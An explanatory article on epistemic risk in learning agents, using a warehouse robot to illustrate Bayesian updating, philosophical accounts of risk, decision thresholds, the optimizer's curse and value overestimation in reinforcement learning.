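# Epistemic risk in learning agents: how a learner comes to hold false beliefs and act on them

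## How a learning agent forms beliefs and acts on them

A learning agent, or learner, is a system that changes its internal model in response to data and uses that model to choose its actions. Examples include a spam filter that adjusts to the messages its owner deletes and an animal that avoids a food after falling ill. A thermostat with a fixed setting is not a learning agent, because its measurements don't change how it responds in the future. Since a learner's inferences can be wrong, it faces epistemic risk, which is the risk of holding a false belief and acting on it. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this problem, often under different names.

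The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual reason for building learners: a designer often has no good model of the agent's surroundings, so the agent has to use data from past experience to help it decide what to do. The lack of a good model also creates the epistemic risk, because nobody has a correct model to check the learned one against.

### The learning loop

A warehouse robot carries boxes from the shelves to a loading bay. The shortest route crosses a patch of floor beside a door, where rain sometimes blows in. If the floor is wet, the robot may skid and drop its load. A detour avoids the patch but takes longer.

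The loop begins with an observation. The robot's camera returns an image of the patch with a bright reflection in it. A smear on the lens or a person tampering with the camera could produce the same brightness, so error can enter before the robot does any reasoning.

The robot then compares the image with its hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world it can consider. This robot has only two hypotheses, that the floor is dry and that it is wet with water. If a forklift has leaked hydraulic oil there, both are false, and the robot can't reach the truth by reasoning more carefully within the class. Learning, as the textbook describes it, typically means finding the model that best fits the data, but the best model available can still be wrong.

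The robot then updates its beliefs by shifting its confidence between the hypotheses. How far it shifts depends on what it takes a reflection to indicate. If reflections coincided with rain in its past data only because the staff switch the lamps on when the sky is dark, the robot will misjudge the floor on a dry evening with the lamps on.

The robot uses its updated beliefs to predict how likely it is to skid if it crosses. It can be right about the water and still get this prediction wrong, for instance because its tyres have worn down since it learned how well they grip. It then chooses an action. Even if the prediction is correct, the robot can choose badly if its goals give too much or too little weight to avoiding a fall.

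The action produces a new observation, and the loop starts again. If the robot crosses the patch, its wheels grip or slip, and it learns something about the patch. Taking the detour teaches it nothing about the patch, so a robot that overestimates the danger may go on overestimating it for years.

### One update, in numbers

The standard rule for the update step is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

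$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The left side is the posterior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose the patch is wet on 10% of mornings, and the camera picks up a strong reflection from 80% of wet floors and 20% of dry ones. The robot sees a reflection:

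$$P(\text{wet} \mid \text{reflection}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

The probability of water has tripled, but the floor is still more likely to be dry. Dry mornings are so much more common than wet ones that they produce eighteen reflections in a hundred mornings, while wet mornings produce eight.

If the robot skids on one wet crossing in four and one dry crossing in a hundred, its chance of skidding now is about 8%. If it crosses without skidding, applying the rule again lowers the probability of water to about 25%. The drop is small because three wet crossings in four also end without a skid, so one safe crossing is only weak evidence that the floor is dry.

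The robot can do all of this arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer. Suppose the warehouse installs brighter lamps, and dry floors now give a strong reflection 80% of the time, just as wet ones do. The reflection then gives no information about whether the floor is wet, so the right answer is the original 10%. A robot that still uses the old 20% figure will keep computing 31%, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error. The oil is a worse case. The probabilities of "dry" and "wet" must add up to one, so the robot divides all its confidence between two false hypotheses. Leaving a hypothesis out of the class amounts to giving it a prior of zero, and updating multiplies the prior, so no evidence can raise it.

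### What a neural network does instead

Most current learning systems do not carry out this calculation. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction, a program measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how this works for large language models. The model receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

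An explicit Bayesian learner keeps all its hypotheses and redistributes confidence among them, while an ordinary network keeps a single setting of its weights and adjusts it during training. The network's hypothesis class is every function it could compute under some setting of the weights, but nobody has written that class down and the network stores no posterior over it. The size of each adjustment depends partly on a step size that the engineers choose. Training on the same photograph twice updates the weights twice, whereas a Bayesian learner that recognised the repeat would count the evidence once.

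A learner can also lose old evidence. When a network learns a sequence of tasks, each new task tends to change weights that earlier tasks relied on, and performance on the earlier tasks gets worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, *AI Autonomy*, 2022). Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't lose evidence this way, because each posterior becomes the next prior and retains the earlier evidence.

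Language models can change in two ways. Training changes their weights. Engineers usually freeze the weights after training, and the model then adjusts only to the text it is given. A model that reads "someone mopped the patch at noon" can use that fact for the rest of the session, but a standard model will lose it by the next session unless the surrounding software stores it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that either kind of change must follow Bayes' rule before we can usefully speak of a model's beliefs.

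### Whether such a system has beliefs

A belief, as the term is used here, is a state of the learner that represents the world as being some way and guides its actions accordingly. This definition is functional, meaning that it identifies a state by its typical causes and effects, and it implies nothing about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists several causal relations that philosophers have taken as characteristic of belief. For example, attending to something in good viewing conditions causes the belief that it has the properties on view. Believing that an action would bring about some outcome, together with desiring that outcome, causes an intention to act. The robot's 31% fits this pattern well enough, because the camera image produced it and, together with the goal of delivering boxes intact, it determines the route.

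It does imply that a belief, unlike a desire, can be mistaken. An agent that believes a wet floor is dry is in error, while an agent that only wants the floor to be dry is unlucky.

Researchers dispute whether language models have any such states. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that they do not. On their account, generating text is a random walk over a network of tokens, with each step drawn from learned probabilities. Nothing in the process separates a true continuation from a false one, so the system is working normally when it produces a fluent fabrication. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) concedes slightly more, holding that if these models have implicit beliefs at all, the beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens, not about floors or water.

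Murray Shanahan wrote in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a "bare-bones" model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Readers took this to mean that no system built on such a model could have beliefs, a reading he rejected in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). His claim is about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He takes its original use to be in situations like walking over to a pot, looking in and reporting whether it is full of water, which a simple chatbot cannot do. The word needs fewer caveats as engineers add cameras, tools and a body. By that measure, it can be applied fairly safely to the warehouse robot but not to a model in a chat window.

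Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the sceptics infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. They accept that this is only a possibility, and their own earlier tests show how easy it is to credit a model with beliefs too soon. Other researchers had trained probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal activations and classify a sentence as true or false. The probes scored above 80% on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, which showed that the probes were detecting something other than truth.

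They therefore set stricter conditions for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent when the wording changes, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. The last condition matters most for epistemic risk because a state can cause harm only if it influences what the model does.

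In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal states drive its answers. They gave two models questions with competing answers, such as a prompt saying that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France. While the model reasoned, they measured how readily each answer could be decoded from its internal states. Amplifying one of the two answers in those states steered the final answer in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases. This is good evidence that the states drive the answer, but weaker evidence of belief in the full sense, because a decodable "Paris" is a concept rather than a claim about France.

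In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 differently worded questions about each case, with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision. Using only a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number for its degree of belief about each case, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions shifted when the same choice was framed as a bet.

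A further test on two models showed that about half the variation in the probabilities a model reported for a single case came from the reasoning text it happened to generate first. So two copies of the same model can form different beliefs from the same facts. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still decline to use the word "belief".

Whether to deny that an agent has beliefs depends on one's theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which combine a language model with memory and planning, can have beliefs under a wide range of theories. It names psychofunctionalism as a possible exception, because that theory defines belief by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition, and language agents are built very differently from humans. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that researchers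 who ascribe degrees of confidence to a model generally mean it literally, but treats whether such states exist as a separate question.

Epistemic risk depends little on whether an agent's internal states count as beliefs. If a robot goes onto a wet floor because an internal state represents the floor as dry, the boxes fall whether or not anyone calls that state a belief. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right in their sceptical view that nothing inside a language model separates truth from falsehood, an agent that uses one to choose its actions will make more mistakes.

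### Uncertainty that evidence can and cannot remove

The robot's 31% reflects a lack of knowledge. The floor is already either wet or dry, and a moisture sensor would show which. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more or better evidence could reduce it. Even if the robot knew the floor was wet, its wheels would still have a one-in-four chance of slipping on each crossing. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because a thousand more crossings would give a more precise estimate of that chance but leave the outcome of the next crossing just as uncertain.

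Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, make the same distinction for software that reads heart ultrasound scans. If blood-flow measurements are missing from a newborn's scan, the system might report a suspected defect with a score of 0.72, and a complete scan could change that. Unavoidable noise in the ultrasound signal remains however much the system knows. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, some skids look random only because the robot can't measure the water depth under each wheel.

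A single probability can hide which kind of uncertainty is present. Two robots might each put the chance that a patch of floor will be wet tomorrow morning at 50%, one because it has checked the patch on a thousand mornings and found it wet on half of them, and the other because it has never been there. A week of dry mornings should barely change the first robot's estimate but should lower the second's considerably.

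### Closed and open environments

So far the possibilities have been fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, which means that everything the system meets in use belongs to a class it met in training. A test hall where the floor is always either dry or wet with water would satisfy this assumption. A working warehouse is an open environment, where the agent can meet objects, events or rules that its model does not contain. For example, cooking oil will eventually leak from a pallet onto the floor.

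One example is a robot that greets hotel guests by name. When a stranger comes in, the robot has to detect that the face is new, ask for a name, take pictures and learn to recognise the guest next time. It also has to tell a guest from a courier, or a person from a dog, which already takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. Novelty is also relative to the agent, since a guest who is new to one robot may be familiar to another.

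Liu and colleagues distinguish things the agent has never encountered from familiar things in unlikely places, such as a deer on a crowded city street. A robot can represent the deer and register it as unexpected. The oil is an unknown unknown, a possibility the warehouse robot does not represent. If the robot can only answer "dry" or "wet", it will classify the oil as one of them, possibly with high confidence.

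## What epistemic risk means

Most philosophers use "epistemic risk" to mean the risk of believing something false. If the warehouse robot mistakes leaked oil for a dry floor, they would say this risk has been realized even if the robot never moves. *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk* (Newton, 2022) follows this usage. The bad event is forming or holding a false belief, and theories differ over what makes the risk of it high or low. Failing to form a belief does not count as a bad event. *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2020) describes a cautious believer who could easily have formed no belief on the evidence she had. Her caution may make her miss some truths, but it doesn't lead her to believe something false.

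Professional risk managers usually measure risk by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its severity. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, suspect that this is a technical definition that departs from ordinary speech. A plane crash is so much worse than an irritating neighbour in the next seat that the product may well be higher for the crash, yet it would be misleading to say that the risk of crashing is greater. A measure of risk for a learning agent still has to include severity, because the agent's false beliefs do damage through the actions they lead to. But philosophers dispute even the role of probability in the definition.

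### The probability of error

On the probabilistic account, which Ebert and colleagues treat as orthodox, the risk of an event depends on how probable the evidence makes it. A belief is risky to the extent that the evidence makes it likely to be false. Newton distinguishes this evidential probability from how often something happens and from credence, which is how strongly someone believes a claim.

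The three can differ. After the warehouse changes its lamps, the robot's credence in water when it sees a reflection is 31%, but the floor is wet on only 10% of such mornings. What its evidence supports depends on whether its data included any sign of the new lamps. If not, 31% is reasonable but still wrong. If risk is judged by what the evidence supports, a belief based on sufficiently misleading evidence could count as low-risk and be false almost every time.

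### Two people with losing tickets

A woman holds a ticket in a fair lottery with odds of fourteen million to one. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds that she has lost. Another ticket holder, who doesn't know the odds, reads the winning numbers in a reliable newspaper and concludes that he has lost. Both are right. *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk* (Yang, 2021) describes the puzzle this raises. Most people judge that only the newspaper reader knows he has lost, yet the woman's belief had one chance in fourteen million of being false, and newspapers misprint numbers more often than that. If knowledge only required a low probability of error, she would have a stronger claim to know than he does.

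In *Risk*, Duncan Pritchard argued that the probabilistic account misses a kind of risk, and offered a modal account in its place. On this view, a belief is risky if it could easily have been false given how the believer formed it. Pritchard explains "easily" with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one. Only a few balls would have to fall differently for the woman's ticket to win, so in some very close world she reasons exactly as she did and is wrong. The newspaper reader would be wrong only if the paper's checks failed, and the worlds where that happens are less close. Pritchard points out that the UK lottery once used the slogan "It could be you", which makes little sense as a claim about the odds but is true if it means that you win in some close world.

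He also compares two bombs. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in the lottery. The other explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, a minor football team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of fourteen million to one for each, but judges the lottery bomb far riskier.

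Ebert and colleagues presented the two cases to 105 people, who tended to prefer facing the second bomb, as Pritchard would expect. But most said that the risk of an explosion was the same in both cases. The stipulated odds are also hard to believe. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a similar football result. If the other two events are equally unlikely and all three are independent, the second bomb has about one chance in 125 billion of exploding. So people may feel that the second bomb is safer only because they correctly sense that it is less likely to explode.

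### Objections to measuring risk by closeness

On the modal account, anything that is true was at maximal risk of being true, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. Ebert and colleagues give the example of a woman about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is as high as it can be, and if it doesn't, the risk is lower. So she can't judge the risk to be low without first taking a view on whether there is any asbestos, which is what she wanted help with.

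Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, reports Pritchard's reply, which distinguishes the actual risk from what someone with limited information could reasonably judge it to be. I think this defends the definition more than its use.

This doesn't help the person with the drill. If she can't reasonably judge that the wall is free of asbestos, she can't reasonably judge that it is free of asbestos in every close world either. If she can reasonably judge that the actual wall is free of it, she doesn't need to consider the other worlds. Grossi accepts the odd consequence and defends it by equating being at risk with not being safe. Someone living above buried nuclear waste was never safe from it, whatever the evidence suggested, and so was at risk.

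The modal account also leaves out how many ways there are to be wrong. Newton describes a third bomb from Ebert and colleagues, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of roughly a billion to one. The balls need to move no further than before, so on this account the bomb is as risky as the one with odds of fourteen million to one. Similarly, selling a billion more tickets would not make the ticket holder's belief any less risky. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, give a similar case in which someone will lose a large sum if a six-sided die lands on 1, and the same sum if a twelve-sided die does. If both dice in fact land on 1, the modal account implies that the two throws were equally risky.

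Yang's objection concerns which safeguards to choose. Suppose a disaster has a 70% chance of happening. One set of safeguards would cut this to 10% and make the disaster a remote possibility. Another safeguard would cut it to 0.01% but leave the disaster a close possibility, as in a lottery where only a few balls would have to fall differently. Yang would choose the second option, and it is hard to see why anyone wouldn't. People may well feel more threatened by close possibilities, but that feeling gives them no reason to accept worse odds.

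Probability therefore seems the better guide for choosing actions. The modal account does, however, capture a difference between ways of forming beliefs. If the newspaper reader had won, he would have read his own numbers and believed that he had won, but if the woman had won, she would still have believed that she had lost. Similarly, a robot that believes the patch is dry only because it is dry on 995 mornings in a thousand will drive into the water on all of the other five, while a robot with a moisture sensor will stop on most of them.

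### Normal worlds and relevant alternatives

Ebert and colleagues propose a normic account, on which the risk of a bad event depends on the normality of the most normal worlds in which it happens. An event is abnormal in this sense if it calls for a special explanation, as when a car fails to start, and not simply if it is infrequent. Some set of numbers has to come up in the lottery, so no special explanation would be needed if the woman's did, and her belief that she lost is therefore risky. A misprint in a reliable newspaper would need explaining. The account avoids the asbestos problem because abnormal things do happen, so one can judge the risk of something to be low without first deciding that it is false.

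One of Newton's cases separates the normic account from the modal one. A trustworthy friend hands her a ticket and says it lost in last week's lottery, but it is actually for a draw still to come. Her belief that the ticket is a loser could easily turn out false, so it is modally risky. But given her evidence, which includes the friend's word, it is neither improbable nor abnormal for the belief to be true, and she feels no unease about it. A learner relying on a normally accurate data source is in much the same position when the source fails.

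The normic account supports what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning. A commuter reasons that the car is unlikely to break down and the roads are unlikely to be jammed, so the risk of being late is low. Regulators reason similarly when they disregard every hazard below some small threshold. This inference is invalid if risk is measured by probability, because two small probabilities can add up to a larger one. Ebert and colleagues consider support for checklist reasoning a strength of the normic account, though they grant that the practices relying on it may need reform. Hirvelä and Paterson consider it a weakness. Someone who loses a bet if a die shows 5 or 6 is at greater risk than someone who loses only on a 6, and this difference can't be explained by closeness or normality.

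Their own theory measures the risk of an event by the share of worlds in which it happens, with closer worlds given more weight. In their example, the actual world has a similarity score of 1 and four others score 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. An event that happens only in the two 0.7 worlds has a risk of 1.4/3, or about 47%. This makes risks additive again, but if all the outcomes of a lottery are about equally close, the risk that the woman's ticket won is again close to one in fourteen million. The theory then no longer seems to give the verdict that made closeness attractive. Ebert and colleagues prefer to keep both the probabilistic and the normic notion, and Grossi keeps the probabilistic and the modal.

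Georgi Gardiner considers which possibilities of error the evidence rules out, instead of using a single scale. A believer has to rule out the relevant alternatives and may ignore far-fetched ones. When more is at stake, she has to rule out more remote possibilities before acting. The printed numbers rule out the possibility that the woman's ticket won, but the odds don't. For the robot, a camera image might rule out a puddle but not clear oil, and whether that matters depends on how fragile the load is. It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant, especially for a learner that can't represent some of them.

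### Gaining truth and avoiding error

None of these accounts settles how much epistemic risk a thinker should accept. A thinker can avoid all error by believing nothing, but would then learn nothing. William James wrote in 1896, "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2025). He insisted that these are two separate commandments, and a thinker can give more weight to one than to the other.

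The trade can be put as a formula. Let a true belief be worth R, let a false one cost W, and let suspending judgement be worth nothing. Believing a claim with probability p is then worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{W}{R + W}$$

Someone who minds a false belief as much as she values a true one can believe anything more than 50% probable. If she minds a false belief nine times as much as she values a true one, she should believe only what is more than 90% probable.

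Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), made the value of a belief depend also on how informative it is. In the simplest case, a thinker has n possible answers to a question, all equally informative, and rejects any answer whose probability is below q/n. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures her boldness. If the question is which of fourteen million lottery combinations won, each has a probability of exactly 1/n, so even the boldest thinker rejects none of them and suspends judgement. If the question is only whether her own ticket won, there are two answers and the cut-off is q/2, so she will conclude that she lost unless she is extraordinarily cautious. On Levi's rule, the risk worth taking therefore depends on the question as well as the evidence.

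Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, applies the idea to degrees of confidence, or credences. He asks which credences a person could rationally pick if they cared only about the epistemic value of those credences. He argues that rationality permits many attitudes to epistemic risk, and therefore many credences on the same evidence. In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Schwarz summarises the view as holding that different rational priors reflect different attitudes to this risk. Boris Babic likewise ties how risky a credence is to how sensitive the thinker is to different kinds of error, such as being confident of a falsehood or doubting a truth.

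Suppose two robots have no data about the patch, and error is the squared distance between credence and truth. The cautious robot starts at 50% for "wet", so its error is 0.25 whether the floor is wet or dry. Any other starting credence has a larger maximum error. The bold robot starts at 10%, so its error is 0.01 if the floor is dry and 0.81 if it is wet. When both see the same reflection under the original lamps, the cautious robot moves to 80% and the bold one to about 31%, and on Pettigrew's view neither need be irrational. Their credences converge as good evidence accumulates, so their attitudes to epistemic risk matter most when data are scarce.

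### When the cost of error sets the standard of evidence

James's trade-off concerns the value of truth itself. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that practical consequences matter too. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

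Carl Hempel called this danger inductive risk. He held that values bear on whether to accept a hypothesis but not on how strongly the evidence supports it. Richard Jeffrey had gone further, arguing that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. An agent follows Jeffrey's advice if it stores a probability of water and considers the consequences of being wrong only when it chooses a route.

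That separation is not entirely clean. In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that inductive risk also enters earlier, when researchers choose methods and describe their data. Her examples included studies of dioxin in which pathologists disagreed over whether slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises the chance of a false alarm but lowers the chance of missing a real danger. The robot's engineers make a similar trade-off before the robot calculates any probability, when they decide how bright a patch has to be to count as a "strong reflection".

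### The robot's threshold

Suppose that crossing the patch is worth +1 if the floor is dry and −99 on average if it is wet, and that going round is worth 0. If p is the chance that the floor is wet, the expected value of crossing is

$$(1 - p)(+1) + p(-99) = 1 - 100p$$

The robot should cross only if p is below 1%, which means it must be more than 99% sure that the floor is dry. This is James's formula with practical stakes in place of the values of truth and error. If the loss from a wet crossing were only 1, the robot would need to be just over 50% sure. This is Rudner's point about the buckles, that we need less confidence when a mistake would be less serious.

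Now suppose the robot believes the chance of water is 0.5% when it is really 5%. It expects +0.5 from crossing, so it crosses, and it gets −4 per crossing on average. Its estimate is off by only 4.5 percentage points. A second robot believes the chance is 20% when it is really 5%, an error more than three times as large. It takes the detour, as a perfectly informed robot would, and so loses nothing. The mistake over the new lamps is also harmless here, because the detour is the better choice at both 31% and 10%.

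An error matters to a decision when the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss from choosing the worse action then depends on how far the truth is from the threshold. Overestimates and underestimates can both cause losses. If the true chance of water were 0.5%, the robot that believed 20% would give up half a point on every trip, though it would never drop a box. Average accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of epistemic risk. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often an agent is right, can also be a poor measure if the agent is well calibrated in general but not near 1%.

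The 20% belief could still cause harm. The learner may also use it in other decisions with different thresholds, such as whether to send for a cleaner, and a different cargo would change the threshold for crossing.

The checklist also fails when each risk is below the limit but their sum is above it. Suppose the chance of water is 0.6%, the chance of oil is 0.6%, the two never occur together, and driving over either loses 99. A robot that compares each hazard separately with the 1% limit will dismiss both. But the chance that one of them is present is 1.2%, so crossing loses 0.2 on average. An agent making a decision has to add up small risks, which favours the probabilistic account over the normic one.

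### When the probability is itself uncertain

To do this calculation, a learner has to estimate p. A robot that has seen 1 wet morning in 200 and a robot that has seen 100 in 20,000 both estimate p at 0.5% and expect +0.5 from crossing. But a patch that is wet on 1% of mornings would produce at most one wet morning in 200 about 40% of the time. The first robot therefore has little reason to think that p is below the threshold, whereas the second has very good reason to think so.

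*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh, 2017) accounts for this difference by defining safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty where the unwanted outcomes are severe enough to count as harm. Risk here is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing them. The two robots face the same estimated risk, but the first is less safe because it knows less. A poor film recommendation would fall outside the definition because it does no serious harm.

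Under this definition, gathering more data can make an agent safer even if its best estimate never changes. The definition does not specify how much expected value the first robot should give up because its estimate is unreliable. One family of methods addresses this by replacing the single probability with a credal set, a set of distributions that the evidence does not rule out, and choosing actions cautiously given all of them.

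### False beliefs in people

People also use "epistemic risk" for the danger that AI systems will give humans false beliefs, for instance through fabricated answers or persuasive propaganda. This is a different problem, because humans rather than the agent hold the false beliefs. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Toryn Klassen, Parand Alamdari and Sheila McIlraith, 2023) describes one form of it, in which an agent pursuing its own goal unintentionally changes what others know or believe.

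The robot might push a "wet floor" sign out of its way and drive round the puddle. It knows the floor is wet and chooses the right route, so it has made no epistemic error of its own. But a worker who comes in later sees no sign, assumes the floor is dry and slips. A robot can also both hold a false belief and pass it on, as when it wrongly believes the floor is dry and tells the worker so.

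## Errors from scarce and self-selected evidence

A learner can reason correctly from accurate data and still be wrong because it has too little data, or because its own choices determined which data it saw. Having too little data matters most for rare harms, since a short record will usually contain none.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Suppose the robot has never fallen on the patch and needs to rule out a fall rate of 1% per crossing. If every crossing carries the same risk p and the crossings are independent, the chance of n crossings without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude 1% at 95% confidence, the robot needs a clean record so long that a 1% hazard would produce it at most 5% of the time:

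$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

It therefore needs 299 crossings without a fall. One fall would raise the number to 473, and excluding a hazard of 0.1% takes 2,995 crossings without a fall.

As a rule of thumb, n trials without an adverse event exclude only event rates above about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, who may mistake a complication rate of zero for proof of safety. A surgeon who has performed 50 operations without complications can exclude only complication rates above about 6%.

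The probability that the patch is safe is different from the 95% and depends on a prior, which has a large influence when the data contain no falls. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that different "noninformative" priors, which statisticians use to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting recommendations. After 299 clean crossings, a uniform prior over the fall rate gives an estimate of 1 in 301, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 600. If a safe crossing gains 1 and a fall loses 400, the robot should take the detour under the uniform prior but cross under the Jeffreys prior.

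The same paper warns that using the 95% upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire. After ten trips without a fall on a new route, the limit is still 26%, so a robot that treated it as the actual risk would go back to an old route where it falls on one trip in ten.

All this assumes the crossings are alike. If the robot crossed only on mornings when the floor looked dry, 299 clean crossings provide very little evidence about wet mornings.

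### The optimizer's curse

A learner that compares several estimates and picks the highest will tend to overrate the option it picks, even if no single estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose the robot tests ten new routes that are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the robot picks the route with the highest estimate, it expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two routes and 0.85 with three.

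Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let V stand for estimates and v for true values, and let c be the chosen option and b the one that is really best. Then

$$V_c - v_c \;\ge\; V_b - v_c \;\ge\; V_b - v_b$$

The left-hand inequality holds because c had the highest estimate, and the right-hand because b has the highest true value. The estimate of b is unbiased, so the last expression averages zero, and the overestimate of the chosen option must average zero or more.

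The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then wins more often. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, as their simulation contained an error. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction gives an average overestimate of 0.54 instead of 0.22, even though the learner picks the best option 73% of the time. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share errors. If a faulty clock makes every route look faster by the same amount, picking the fastest doesn't select for that error.

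An overestimate, like the robot's misjudgements of the wet patch, is harmful only if it leads to a worse choice. If an old route is reliably worth 1, the best-looking new route will appear to beat it 82% of the time, and the robot will then swap a route worth 1 for one worth 0.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior. If the robot's prior is that the true values of routes vary around 0 with variance τ², it should multiply each estimate by τ²/(τ² + 1). When routes vary as much as the noise does, an estimate of 1.54 shrinks to 0.77. This removes the curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the learner would get these probabilities. If the prior greatly overstates how much routes vary, the robot will hardly shrink its estimates.

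### Overestimation in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the method moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

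where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum picks out the best-looking next action, so the optimizer's curse applies to every update. The inflated value then feeds into the estimates for earlier situations.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that in practice an agent's overestimates of value differ between actions and situations, so they can change which action looks best. If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions. The researchers tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari video games. The games involve no chance, which should have made them a favourable case, yet DQN consistently overestimated how well it would do in the games they plotted. In two games where the overestimates became extreme, its scores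 fell as the overestimates began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to pick the next action and a second to value it. An error that makes the first network overrate an action is then less likely to inflate the value the second gives it. Double DQN produced more accurate values and much higher scores on several games. But the second network is an older copy of the first, so the two share errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.

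### Actions missing from the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past actions, without letting it try anything. Engineers use it where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The update still takes the maximum estimated value over every possible action, including actions that never appear in the record, and no data constrain the network's estimates for those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a difficulty beyond ordinary overestimation, since the action with the largest overestimate may also be missing from the data.

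Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They trained agents to control a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same stream of data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent that learned from a million steps by an expert soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

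*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that the actions such agents estimate to be most valuable almost always lie at the very edge of the permitted range, even though the actions in the paper's datasets had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the possible maximum. Similarly, the warehouse robot might have records of driving at moderate speeds, see that faster trips earned more, and conclude that full speed was best.

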